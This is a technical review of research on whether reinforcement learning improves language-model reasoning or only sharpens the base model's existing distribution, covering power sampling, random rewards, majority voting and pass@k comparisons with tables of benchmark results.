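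A control experiment tests sharpening at the remaining positions. Every RL-REPLACE answer on AIME began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues also forced the starting model to begin with that word. This alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. They then used the starting model's own top-1 token wherever the two models' top-1 tokens differed. This sharpens the starting model at exactly the positions where RL-REPLACE intervenes, and it raised accuracy by another 1.5 points, to 14.7%. Using the RL model's tokens at those positions instead raised accuracy by 5.2 points over the opening alone. Most of the later benefit therefore comes from choosing a different token rather than from always choosing the starting model's top-1 token.

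Part of the effect of "Alright" may reflect the model learning to respond to the prompt more than any change in reasoning. In 43% of cases, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the starting model was continuing the chat format instead of answering the question. The share of answers without a valid final result also fell from 41% to 3% during training. A purely pretrained model has to learn how to respond to the prompt, so its measured gain from RL includes that learning.

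The later replacements are harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-REPLACE answers to 19 problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording. Only 2.6% were opening words or words of reflection such as "Wait", which RL-trained models often use before checking a result. Adding such words by rule did not help. Forcing "Wait" when the starting model began a new section after a formula cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The RL model's choices depend on the context, so neither a list of favoured words nor a general push towards reflection can substitute for them.

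All 16 answers to a problem start from the same prompt, so the most likely first token must have changed to "Alright" on every one of the 120 problems. RL therefore moved the mode of the first-token distribution each time. Whole-answer sharpening could cause such a change, but according to Tomihari and Sato's formula, it favours first tokens whose continuations are concentrated. RL-REPLACE answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the starting model. Longer answers usually leave more ways to continue, so whole-answer sharpening would probably work against this change, although nobody has measured the entropy of these continuations.

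### Why RL changes so few tokens

The form of the policy-gradient update may explain why the changes are sparse. When the model samples a token with probability p, the update pushes that token's logit in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* shows that, for DAPO, the sizes of these pushes add up to

2|w|(1 − p)

where w is the advantage multiplied by a correction for how much the policy has changed since it generated the answer. For a token with p = 0.99 the total is 0.02|w|, and for one with p = 0.2 it is 1.6|w|, or 80 times as much. A model is confident about most tokens in a mathematical text, so most positions receive only small updates.

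The paper describes training as focused on low-probability tokens, but training pushes a token only when the model samples it. Averaged over all samples, the push on a token with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), so a token with p = 0.001 receives about 1/160 of the push that a token with p = 0.2 does. The average push is therefore largest for tokens with mid-range probabilities, as we would expect if most promoted tokens were already among the model's top few choices before training.

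Rare tokens still seem to matter for training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO but could sample only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, its performance dropped substantially, and stricter filters made it worse. The filter also creates a mismatch between the distribution that generates the answers and the one the algorithm updates, so lost exploration may not be the only cause.

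The tokens with the largest Δ log p had low probabilities both before and after training. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 has a Δ log p of 3.9, more than twice that of a token that goes from 0.2 to 0.8, but only the second becomes the most likely token. A large Δ log p is therefore poor evidence that a mode has moved.

### Selection, or decisions the starting model would not make

Akgül and colleagues describe their results as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". They support this with ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't need repeated rounds of sampling. It draws 20 answers per problem from the starting model and keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers. At high-entropy positions, it raises the probability of tokens from right answers and lowers the probability of tokens from wrong ones, while a KL term limits changes at the other positions. ReasonMaxxer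 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%, compared with 65.6% for the GRPO model and 73.2% for the PPO model.

The starting model's own samples therefore contain enough information to produce much of the gain on this benchmark, which is good evidence for selection. It is not evidence for sharpening in the strict sense, because ReasonMaxxer needs answers labelled right or wrong and weights tokens by the advantage of the answer, as policy gradients do. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on only the right answers raised accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both right and wrong answers raised it to 50.2%.

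The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* instead refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make". This is true in the sense that the starting model's most likely token was different, but the starting model may still have been able to make those decisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that RL creates reasoning paths unavailable to the starting model. Failing a problem 16 times is weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved about as many problems as the RL model.

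For single tokens, the two descriptions fit the same facts. If RL raises a token from second place with a probability of 0.2 to first place with 0.8, it has selected an option that was already available, but the starting model would usually have chosen a different token. The descriptions no longer fit the same facts when an answer needs many such choices.

Suppose a solution passes through 20 forks, the needed token at each fork has a probability of 0.2 before RL and 0.8 afterwards, and the tokens between forks are certain. The probability of the whole solution is then 0.2²⁰ before training, or about 1 in 10¹⁴, and 0.8²⁰ afterwards, or about 1 in 87. In 1,024 samples, the trained model would write this solution about 12 times, while the starting model would almost certainly never write it, even though every token in it was a plausible choice.

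If the solution is 1,000 tokens long, the two models agree perfectly at 98% of its positions, which is similar to what Meng and colleagues found for SimpleRL. They also give the rule that the KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each position. Each of the 20 forks, where only two tokens are possible, contributes 0.83, for a total of 16.6. The average over all 1,000 positions is below 0.02, so readers could easily mistake the change for a negligible one.

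The example probably exaggerates how much RL raises the chance of a correct answer, because a problem seldom has just one solution path. If a different token at most forks leads to another correct solution, the starting model can miss this path every time and still solve the problem. SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2024 was about three times that of the starting model, while a single necessary fork of this kind would be enough for a fourfold increase. This suggests few forks are necessary on the problems the starting model sometimes solves, though an average over problems is weak evidence about those it almost never solves.

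Small changes in confidence also compound. If RL raises the probability of each token in a 1,000-token answer from 0.98 to 0.99, the whole answer becomes about 25,000 times as probable. The top-1 token is still the same at every position, and a top-p filter of 0.7 keeps only that token, so the divergence between the filtered distributions is zero everywhere.

Similar next-token probabilities before and after RL don't guarantee that whole-answer modes survive. For example, two 500-token answers might differ only in whether token 100 is "so" or "hence", with the rest of the text equally probable after either word. Before RL, "so" has probability 0.6 and "hence" has 0.4, and the answer with "so" is a mode under one-token edits. If RL swaps these probabilities, that answer stops being a mode, and the one with "hence" can become one. The JS divergence between the next-token distributions before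 and after RL is 0.02 at token 100 and zero at the other 499 positions.

Suppose that the two tokens at position 100 begin different solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. Swapping only that token would make the rest of the answer nonsensical, so the two solutions are not neighbours, and each can be a mode. The same change in probabilities, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, then changes the top-1 token but can leave both modes in place. Telling the two cases apart requires scores for the complete answers and their neighbours, which none of the four studies reports.

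## Reproducing the gains by sharpening alone

If RL only sharpens the starting model, sharpening that model directly, without any information about which answers are right, should produce the same gains. Several groups have run this test since 2025.

If sharpening alone matches RL, the starting model's probabilities must already contain enough information to pick out correct answers, so the gain from RL is not evidence that the reward added anything. RL and sharpening may still produce different models, because the answers a checker accepts are often the ones the starting model is already confident in. If sharpening alone falls short, RL must have done something that this form of sharpening cannot do, provided the researchers carried out the sharpening accurately and chose a sensible form of it. Those conditions are hard to meet, because nobody can sample from the power distribution exactly,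 and any other transformation that preserves the ranking of answers also keeps every mode in place.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du draw approximate samples from the power distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is too large to compute. They use α = 4, and the procedure for one answer is as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
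2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm compares the new version with the old one and either accepts it or keeps the old one.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block and the process repeats, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The algorithm accepts a new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

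min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where p is the starting model's probability for the whole text so far, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If the proposals came from the model at temperature 1, the ratio would reduce to the new segment's probability divided by the old one's, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, the algorithm would always accept a likelier segment, and would accept one half as likely with probability 1/8. At the temperature of 1/4 that Karan and Du use, the probabilities of the chosen tokens cancel as well. What remains depends on how concentrated the next-token distributions were along each version, so the algorithm tends to keep the version about which the model was more certain.

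Karan and Du compared this method with GRPO training on the MATH dataset. They tested both on MATH-500, HumanEval (164 Python programming problems with unit tests) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the accuracy of a single answer in percent. The first two models are purely pretrained, and Phi-3.5-mini is instruction-tuned.

| Model | Benchmark | Starting model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
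|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
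| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. It also beats GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO training used only mathematics. Its largest wins are on Phi-3.5-mini, but these are weak evidence about how RL improves models, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

Lowering the temperature alone provides 63% to 77% of power sampling's gain on MATH-500. This token-level sharpening takes no extra computation, whereas power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

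### Why a model can improve on its own outputs

A model can improve by training on its own answers, even though they give it no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute the improvement to computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but it must search to find the most probable one. Training can store the result of that search in the weights, so the model later produces the answer directly.

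Tomihari and Sato restate the formal definition of sharpening. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives a total probability of at least 1 − δ to the starting model's most probable answer, or answers if several tie. Huang and colleagues analyse how many samples two sharpening methods need. The first samples N answers, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on it. The second is RL with a KL penalty and the starting model's log-probability as the reward.

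When answers are long, the most probable one may never appear among the N samples from which the best-of-N method selects. Full sharpening by this method is therefore practical only for short answers or for prompts on which the model is already fairly certain. For long answers, keeping the most probable sample may still be an improvement. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Huang and colleagues found that selecting answers by their log-probability improved accuracy over greedy decoding on a range of benchmarks.

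The definition does not mention correctness, so whether the sharpened answers are right is a separate question for each model and task.

### Random rewards and single examples

Some RL experiments come close to sharpening by accident, because their rewards contain little or no information about correctness. If rewards are random, every answer has the same average reward, so the exact policy gradient is zero. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. They also improved accuracy by rewarding wrong answers. They traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. On average, clipping favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

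Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. However, Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Sharpen Without Search* cites this sensitivity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a reason to give results on other model families equal weight. In the same paper, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/4 raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but by only 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may help explain the difference. A training signal that made a model more confident could therefore look like learning on the Qwen model and do nothing on the Llama one. Only the Llama model is instruction-tuned, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the evidence for sharpening comes from models that gain unusually large amounts from it.

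Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied RLVR to a single problem and recovered most of the gain that researchers usually attribute to training on thousands, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* notes. One problem contains very little mathematics, so this also suggests that the pretrained model already had the ability. But a checker still marked each attempt as right or wrong, so the result shows that a small amount of correct feedback can be enough. In the random-reward experiment, one model improved without any correct feedback.

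### One training procedure with four objectives

Comparing a sampling method with a trained model leaves many differences uncontrolled. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (April 2026) instead used the same RL procedure for sharpening and for task reward, and changed only the objective.

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty towards | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correctness | None | Any mix of correct answers |
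| Tilted sampling | Correctness | Power distribution | Power distribution, tilted by reward |
| Distribution sharpening | Starting model's log-probability | None | The most probable answer |
| Tempered sampling | None | Power distribution | Power distribution |

All three starting models were instruction-tuned. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the harder DeepScaleR dataset for 1,000 steps. They also tested power sampling and beam search, which builds an answer token by token while keeping the few most probable partial answers. The table shows the two smaller models' accuracy on MATH-500.

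| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 |
| Distribution sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 |
| Distribution sharpening, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Distribution sharpening, fixed length, end of training | 60.0 | 44.5 |
| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Task reward, fixed length, end of training | 65.8 | 50.6 |

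Under pure sharpening, accuracy first improved and then collapsed. In the training curves of Qwen3-4B, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell, so the optimiser was still improving the objective and did not cause the collapse.

The researchers trace the collapse to answer length, because short answers tend to be more probable than long ones. If the model has even a one-in-a-million chance of stopping after a few words, that useless answer is far more probable than any single solution of several hundred tokens. The answers became shorter as training continued.

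To test this explanation, the researchers made every training answer the same length. The model kept generating past its normal stopping point, and the log-probability covered all the tokens. For evaluation, they cut the answer at the first stopping point. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's final accuracy from 19.6% to 60.0%, and Llama's from 1.9% to 44.5%, so length caused most of the collapse. But even with equal lengths, sharpening improved Qwen by only 1.7 points over the starting model, compared with 8.6 for ordinary task reward. For Llama, the gains were 6.3 and 13.3 points.

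In Karan and Du's experiment, RL with GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average answer on MATH-500 from 600 to 671 tokens, although a process that moved the model towards its most probable whole answers should shorten them. Power sampling lengthened the average answer to 679 tokens, which suggests that ten attempts per block did not bring the sampler close to the exact power distribution.

In tilted sampling, a strong enough reward prevents the collapse. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-3B ended at 19.4% for β = 0.01 and 65.6% for β = 0.0001. The condition for a mode to survive explains how this can happen. Suppose a correct solution has a log-probability of −60 and a short wrong answer has −15. At α = 4, the short answer leads by 4 × 45 = 180. The reward for a correct answer adds 1/β, which is 100 for β = 0.01 and 10,000 for β = 0.0001, so the correct solution wins only with the smaller β. At α = 2,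 the short answer leads by only 90, so β = 0.01 is small enough. Qwen2.5-3B reached 63.7% with those settings.

Sharpening during sampling still did well on the easier benchmark. Beam search beat task reward for Qwen2.5-3B. The results look different for Qwen3-4B on two harder competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
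| Starting model | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, α = 1 | 22.4 | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Distribution sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Distribution sharpening, end of training | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Tempered sampling, α = 1.25, end of training | 35.2 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| Task reward, end of training | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
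| Tilted sampling, α = 1, β = 0.0001, end of training | 45.3 | 35.8 | 16.0 |

The researchers' results at α = 1 cast doubt on their conclusion that power sampling is worse than ordinary sampling on these problems. At α = 1 the power distribution is the starting model itself, so the sampler should match the starting model's accuracy, but it scores 4 to 12 points lower. On MATH-500, it scores 47.7% for Qwen2.5-3B instead of 58.3%. Something in the sampler or its settings seems to reduce accuracy regardless of α. Raising α from 1 to 4 within the same sampler improves accuracy on all three competitions.

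The comparison among the trained models doesn't depend on this sampler. Task reward did better than sharpening on every competition and remained stable to the end of training, but sharpening explains a real part of the gain for this model. Mild sharpening with α = 1.25 produced about half of task reward's gain on AIME 2024, 15% on AIME 2025 and 82% on HMMT. These shares are imprecise because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. Choosing the best checkpoint or the best α also requires checking answers, so the more favourable sharpening results partly depend on information about correctness.

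### Training a model to match the power distribution

If existing samplers do not reach the power distribution, their scores are weak evidence about it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* (October 2026) examines a faster sampler, Power-SMC, which extends many partial answers in parallel, weights them and copies those with high weights. With 64 partial answers and α = 4, the effective number of partial answers fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final answers came from six distinct openings. Changing α hardly affected the likelihood of the samples. A simpler method keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC, so Power-SMC's gains seem to come mostly from selecting probable text.

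The researchers therefore used a method called Power-RLOO to train models towards the power distribution. The model samples at temperature 1/α from the start, which provides the token-level sharpening, so training only has to correct for how probable the continuations of each token are. The table gives accuracy at α = 4. "Best of N" means sampling several answers at low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

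| Model | Benchmark | Starting model | Low temperature | Best of N | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| | GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| | GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.6 | Collapsed |
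| | GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 31.9 | Collapsed |

The researchers describe the gains as noisy and model-specific. Power-RLOO did best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made little difference to Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA, and made the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B collapse towards very short answers. They suggest that instruction tuning prevents this collapse by teaching a model how long an answer should be. But the instruction-tuned 3B models in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* collapsed at the same α, so instruction tuning does not reliably prevent it.

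The paper overstates the case for simple selection by saying that best-of-N beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, when its table shows the opposite for both models that Power-RLOO trained successfully. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with RL that rewards correct answers. It shows that the power distribution is an unreliable target, but not how far an RL-trained model is from that distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search*, also from October 2026, reports much larger gains from a related method, on-policy power distillation (OPPD). At each step, the model writes 16 candidate answers at temperature 1/4. A frozen copy of the starting model scores them in blocks of 64 tokens, and these scores determine which partial answers to copy or discard and how strongly to train on each finished one. No step uses a reference answer. When a candidate finishes early, the algorithm keeps lowering its weight at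 the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. This probably matters a great deal, because it avoids the length bias that ruined the other runs. It also means that the method no longer targets exactly the power distribution.

OPPD raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.3% to 73.3% at temperature 1. At temperature 1/4, the untrained model scored 70.1% and the trained one 78.5%, so training added 8.4 points to what low temperature achieves alone. The 78.5% is about the same as a published GRPO result of 78.0%. In a direct comparison starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, OPPD beat GRPO by about four points on MATH-500. But the GRPO run was small, with 600 prompt draws, and 39% of its groups produced no gradient because all their answers had the same reward. The researchers warn against treating this run as a measure of what GRPO can do with more training.

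They also applied OPPD to models that RL had already trained. For deepseek-math-7b-rl, lowering the temperature did not improve accuracy on MATH-500, but OPPD raised it from 47.1% to 51.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.9 to 7.9 points. If RL had already sharpened whole answers as far as was useful, OPPD should not have helped. RL seems to have already provided the benefit of token-level sharpening, but not the full benefit of whole-answer sharpening. This argues against simply equating RL with the power distribution, although RL could still have sharpened whole answers partly.

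The researchers also call OPPD and GRPO complementary. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised MATH-500 accuracy to 64.0%, and adding OPPD raised it by 9.25 points to 73.25%, the same score OPPD reached without GRPO. On GSM8K, the combination scored 79.4%, below the 86.5% of OPPD alone. On AIME, the combination did slightly better than either method alone, 12.9% against 10.8%, a difference of five answers out of 240. For this model, sharpening alone could therefore achieve most of what GRPO did on the easier benchmarks.

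### More correct samples, worse majority answers

Sharpening can improve a distribution by one measure and worsen it by another. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied majority voting over several sampled answers in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. In one representative case, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

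For example, suppose a model has two correct solutions with probability 0.2 each, one wrong solution with probability 0.25, and 35 other wrong solutions with probability 0.01 each, and each wrong solution gives a different result. The correct solutions total 0.40, so a majority vote would favour the correct result. Sharpening with α = 4 almost eliminates the 35 less likely wrong solutions and raises the accuracy of a single answer from 0.40 to 0.45. But it also raises the probability of the leading wrong solution from 0.25 to 0.55, so the majority vote now favours a wrong result.

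Yang and colleagues tested three models on programming, olympiad mathematics and physics. With α = 4, accuracy after voting fell in seven of nine cases, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest fall was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on mathematics. However, they drew eight answers from the starting model and weighted each in proportion to its probability raised to the power 3, instead of drawing new samples from the power distribution. With this weighting, a lead of 5 in log-probability becomes a factor of about 3 million, so one answer usually decides the vote. The experiment is therefore close to picking the most probable of eight answers, and it may exaggerate the harm that exact power sampling would do. In a separate check, weighted and repeated Power-SMC runs agreed on 99.6% of questions, but this does not rule out exaggeration because the check used Power-SMC's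 own candidates instead of samples from the starting model.

The same exponent also changes some prompts far more than others. For α close to 1, the KL divergence from the starting model is approximately

½ (α − 1)² Var(log p(y))

where the variance is over the starting model's answers to that prompt. If one prompt's log-probabilities are three times as spread out as another's, the same small increase in α moves its distribution about nine times as far.

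Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each answer's log-probability with its rank among the eight, and limited the extra weight that the top answers could receive. Accuracy then never fell by more than about one point, and it improved in five of the nine cases. This method never boosts a less probable answer more than a more probable one, so it preserves the ranking, as the power distribution does. Both methods are pure sharpening on the strict reading, yet they give very different results. A failure of the power distribution doesn't refute the strict reading, because RL might resemble a gentler transformation that also preserves the ranking.

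### Equal accuracy and equal distributions

When sharpening the starting model matches RL's accuracy on a benchmark, the model's probabilities must already have contained enough information to reach that score. A large gain from RL for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is not evidence of new reasoning ability, because sampling the starting model at a lower temperature produces most of the gain.

Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence that the two distributions are the same. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. The starting model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 80 of them and 0.4 on the other 20, for an average accuracy of 56%. Extreme sharpening makes the model always right on the 80 problems and always wrong on the 20. RL might instead raise the probability of the right answer to 0.8 on every problem. Both models would be 80% accurate, but the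 sharpened one would never solve the 20 harder problems, while the RL model would solve almost all of them within four attempts.

In Karan and Du's results, power sampling and GRPO had similar accuracy but produced clearly different distributions of answers. Their scores on MATH-500 differed by less than four points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But GRPO's answers were concentrated at the highest likelihoods under the starting model, while power sampling's were more spread out. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1.

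*Sharpen Without Search* reports a more relevant measurement. At each position, the researchers plot the trained model's log-probabilities for the 200 most likely tokens against the starting model's. If training had only lowered the temperature, the points would lie on a straight line with a slope above 1. The fitted slope was 2.02 for a small Qwen model trained with OPPD, and 1.14 after ordinary distillation. In the same plot for an RL-trained model, reordered tokens would appear as points off the line. This would not be a complete test, because sharpening the distribution over whole answers can also reorder tokens.

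Splitting the problems by whether the starting model's most probable answer is right makes accuracy more useful for distinguishing sharpening from task reward. When that answer is right, both raise accuracy. When it is wrong, strong sharpening should lower accuracy, while task reward should raise it.

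## Whether training reaches answers the starting model does not produce

Under the weak reading of the sharpening claim, a trained model produces only answers that its starting model already produces at a realistic rate. Single-answer accuracy cannot test this, because a rise from 10% to 40% may come entirely from problems that the starting model already solved sometimes. Researchers instead draw many answers per problem from both models and check which problems each model solves at least once.

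### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so Yue and colleagues sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With 128 answers, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.235. Using every possible group of 16 gives a less noisy estimate than cutting the 128 answers into eight separate groups.

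This advantage disappears when k equals n, because there is then only one group and each problem scores either 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so their estimate is least precise at the right-hand end of the curve, which matters most for their argument.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its pass@k. Suppose the starting model solves each problem 10% of the time, while the trained model solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% of the problems on average, compared with 10% for the starting model. With seven attempts, the starting model solves 52% and the trained model 50%.

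### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared the pretrained models Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They used six benchmarks and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on the hardest ones. The RL models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B starting model led by about nine points at k = 128. Two stronger RL models, one trained with DAPO, began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but still fell behind.

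Lists of the solved problems show the same thing. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench programming problems, an instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The paper's tables don't fully support its summary claim that starting models consistently outperform trained ones at large k. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The table gives the results for GRPO as percentages.

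| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved slightly more of MATH-500 than the starting model. Three of the other five algorithms tested (PPO, RLOO and a variant called Reinforce++) matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on both tests. The margins are about a point, or a handful of problems, so they aren't evidence of expansion, but these results do suggest that the losses come mostly from training for longer. At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, single-answer accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 on unseen ones, so part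 of the shrinkage may be overfitting to a small training set.

Yue and colleagues also tested a simple version of the sharpening claim, that RL only lowers the temperature at every token. If so, raising the temperature again would restore the starting model and its pass@k. They raised the RL model's temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the starting model's, so a single change of temperature doesn't undo everything RL did.

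The study also compared RL with distillation. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a clearly higher pass@k than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k measured. Fine-tuning can therefore raise pass@k even at large k.

### What perplexity can and cannot show

Yue and colleagues next asked whether the starting model could have written the RL model's answers. They took 16 answers from the RL model to each of two AIME problems and calculated the answers' perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity is

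exp(−(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens. It is 1 for a text that the model was certain to write, and higher for more surprising texts. The RL model's answers were about as unsurprising to the starting model as the least surprising of its own answers. The researchers concluded that the starting model was highly likely to generate such answers.

Two problems are very few, and that conclusion wouldn't follow even from many, because perplexity averages over tokens and a few improbable choices barely change it in a long text. The 1,000-token solution with 20 forks in the earlier example has a perplexity of only 1.03 under the starting model, yet that model would almost never produce it. Whether a problem is within reach depends on the total probability of all its correct solutions, which sampling measures more directly.

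### Lucky answers

Most mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, and with enough attempts a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Language models don't guess at random, but accidental correct answers probably favour the starting model, because a model that spreads its wrong answers more widely has more chances to hit the right number. *The Invisible Leash* reports the entropy of the final answers among 32 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, it fell from 2.37 for Qwen2.5-32B to 1.12 after DAPO training, equivalent to going from about eleven equally common answers to about three.

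Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this their main objection to pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) and the final answer are correct. According to *The Invisible Leash*, their results on this measure give more support to the view that RL encourages correct reasoning.

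Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They looked at the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the RL model did so for 23. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning and left out one other problem as ambiguous. They found sound solutions for five of six hard problems from the starting model and four of six from the RL model. The starting model also overtook the RL models in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

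So luck alone is unlikely to explain the crossing curves, but the hand checks cover few problems, and luck may well account for part of the gap. Grading the reasoning automatically doesn't fully prevent false passes. If a grader accepts one bad solution in 5,000, a model with no sound solution still has an 81% chance of passing at least once in 8,192 attempts.

### Gains and losses, question by question

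An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so *The Invisible Leash* sorts each question by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither solved it at least once. The paper calls the set of questions a model solved that model's empirical support. This is the literature's observed support, counted by question. The paper uses 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question for most mathematics tests and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects, but only 256 for OLMo-2.

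| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
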